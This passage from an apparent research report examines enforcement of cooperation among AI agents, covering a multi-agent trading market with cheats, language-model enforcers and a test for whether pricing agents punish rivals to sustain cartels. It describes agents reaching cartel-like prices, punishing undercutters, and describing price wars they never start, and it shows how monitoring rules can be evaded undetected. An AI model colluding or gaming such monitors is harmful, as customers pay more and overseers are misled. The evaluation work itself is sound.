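The institution is meant to satisfy $pS \geq \Delta\pi$, where $p$ is the chance that collusion leads to sanctions, $S$ is the loss from them and $\Delta\pi$ is what a firm gains by colluding. This is the earlier deterrence condition in different notation, but it leaves out false penalties. As an example, using settings from the study that the experiment replicates, suppose each firm can produce one good for 40 per unit and the other for 50, and the price of each good is 100 minus half of its total output. Competing firms earn about 1,444 each per round. If they divide the market, each earns 1,800, a gain of 356. An institution that sanctions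 half of the cases would need to impose a loss of about 711 per round of collusion.

The same example shows how firms could switch to a form of collusion that the collusion scale does not detect. Competing firms each produce about 47 units of their cheaper good and 27 of the other, and the price is about 63. If both cut all production by a quarter, the price rises to 72.5 and each earns about 1,588. The scale is based on each firm's share of each market and its mix of products. Neither changes, so the pair would score zero, even though customers pay more than the 70 they would pay in a divided market. A trial like this should therefore judge success by prices too.

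The firms in the last condition also received a notice every round with their current status, the penalties and advice on how to recover. These reminders may have influenced them independently of the fines. Sending the same notices without fines would show how much the fines contributed.

Ng and Shen adapted this institution for a market of 18 DeepSeek-V3 agents. Each agent produced one of three goods and needed the other two, so it had to trade. It could cheat by taking a partner's goods without delivering its own. Four programmed cheats joined after 50 rounds, four more after 100 and eight more after 150. The table shows the average total gain of the original agents under eight arrangements.

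| Arrangement | Rounds 1–50, no added cheats | Rounds 151–200, 16 added cheats | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary mediator that carries out trades | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Agents can change trading partners | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Outside regulator | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Communication only | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts with penalties | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
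| Court that hears complaints | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Agents punish each other | 189 | 160 | 685 |

The regulator made no difference before the cheats arrived, but by the end the agents were gaining 13% more with it than with communication alone. With only one run per arrangement, this difference could be due to chance. This part of the experiment also provides little evidence about deterrence, because the programmed cheats would have cheated whatever the penalty, and the regulator could stop them only by suspending them.

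The regulator's rules would also have missed some cheating and flagged some honest agents. An agent could cheat in two trades out of five without setting off an alarm, as long as it didn't cheat the same partner three times within five rounds. An honest agent set off an alarm if it completed fewer than two trades in five rounds, even if this was because nobody wanted to trade with it.

The court did badly even before the cheats arrived. A victim gained 2, after the filing fee, if its complaint succeeded and lost 3 if it was rejected, so complaining was worthwhile for anyone more than 60% sure of winning. The court checked complaints against a public record of trades, so victims should have been nearly certain of winning, but they seldom complained. Builders who rely on agents to report violations should test whether the agents do.

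The most successful arrangement was the mediator. If both partners handed a trade to it, it carried out the exchange and neither could cheat. It restricted the partners' actions with their consent instead of penalising them. This worked here because a trade is clearly defined and passes through a system that can complete or cancel it.

If the enforcer is a language model, its decisions need a separate test. In a game like Alam and Rai's, *Outraged AI* (2025) made language models the uninvolved third player, who may punish an unfair division of money. The other two players were simulated, so the study can show how a model decides to punish but not whether its punishments deter anyone.

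### Checking what the enforcer protects

Agents can also enforce agreements that harm everyone else. In a cartel, firms keep prices high together, although each could gain customers by undercutting the others. The cartel lasts if the others punish any firm that does. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, October 2026) introduces a test for such punishment. The test copies a running market, forces one firm in the copy to cut its price for one period, and compares its rival's behaviour in the two versions. If both firms charge 1.81 and one drops to 1.63, a rival that matches the cut will charge 1.63 in the copy and still charge 1.81 in the original.

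High prices alone can't show whether a cartel is being enforced. Tran and Yu trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion parameters against two kinds of rival, then paired each trained model with a copy of itself.

| | Trained against a rival that copied its last price | Trained against a rival that often undercut it |
|---|---|---|
| Profit compared with competition | 1.50 times | 1.49 times |
| Partner's response to a 10% price cut | None | Matches it in full |
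| Gain from the cut, in periods of competitive profit | +0.39 | −0.18 |

The first pair had learned to expect punishment that neither firm would carry out, so either could have profited by undercutting. In the second pair, undercutting lost money. The difference matters to a regulator because a single price-cutter could break up the first arrangement but not the second. But the enforcement appeared in only four of nine training runs, and price cuts of 5% or less were still profitable.

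Models that received only instructions, without training in the market, seldom punished. Of nine such pricing agents, only GPT-5.2 did. It matched a 10% price cut in full, whereas a firm maximising only its current profit would have followed about 37% of it. Even so, it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. None of the trading agents punished unless told to, including GPT-5.5, the newest model in the study. Several models wrote about price wars that they never started, so an agent's stated plans are weak evidence of what it will do.

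These are punishments among rivals, so they don't show how GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.5 would respond to an outside enforcer. The best evidence on that is the *Institutional AI* trial, which used smaller and older models. None of these experiments included the strongest models of autumn 2026.

Tran and Yu's method could still be useful for testing an outside enforcer. The builder copies a running simulation, forces one agent to defect and checks whether the enforcer penalises it. This can replace the staged actions for measuring the two error rates, and it also shows how much an agent gains on average by defecting. Copies aren't always exact, because models on another company's servers may give different answers to the same question. In the audit, repeated calls to OpenAI's models agreed only 23% to 45% of the time even when nothing was changed, so the builder needs many pairs of runs.

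The builder should also make an agent take an action that helps outsiders but hurts the group. Suppose the companies at the warehouse also sell deliveries, and the enforcer penalises any quote more than 5% below the average, to prevent what the companies call reckless pricing. In a trial, the enforcer might achieve full cooperation with no false penalties and at almost no cost, while customers pay 10 for a delivery that would otherwise cost 8. If the builder makes one company quote 8 and the enforcer penalises it, the enforcer is protecting a cartel. The trial will show this only if the builder counts the customers' losses as well as the companies' gains.
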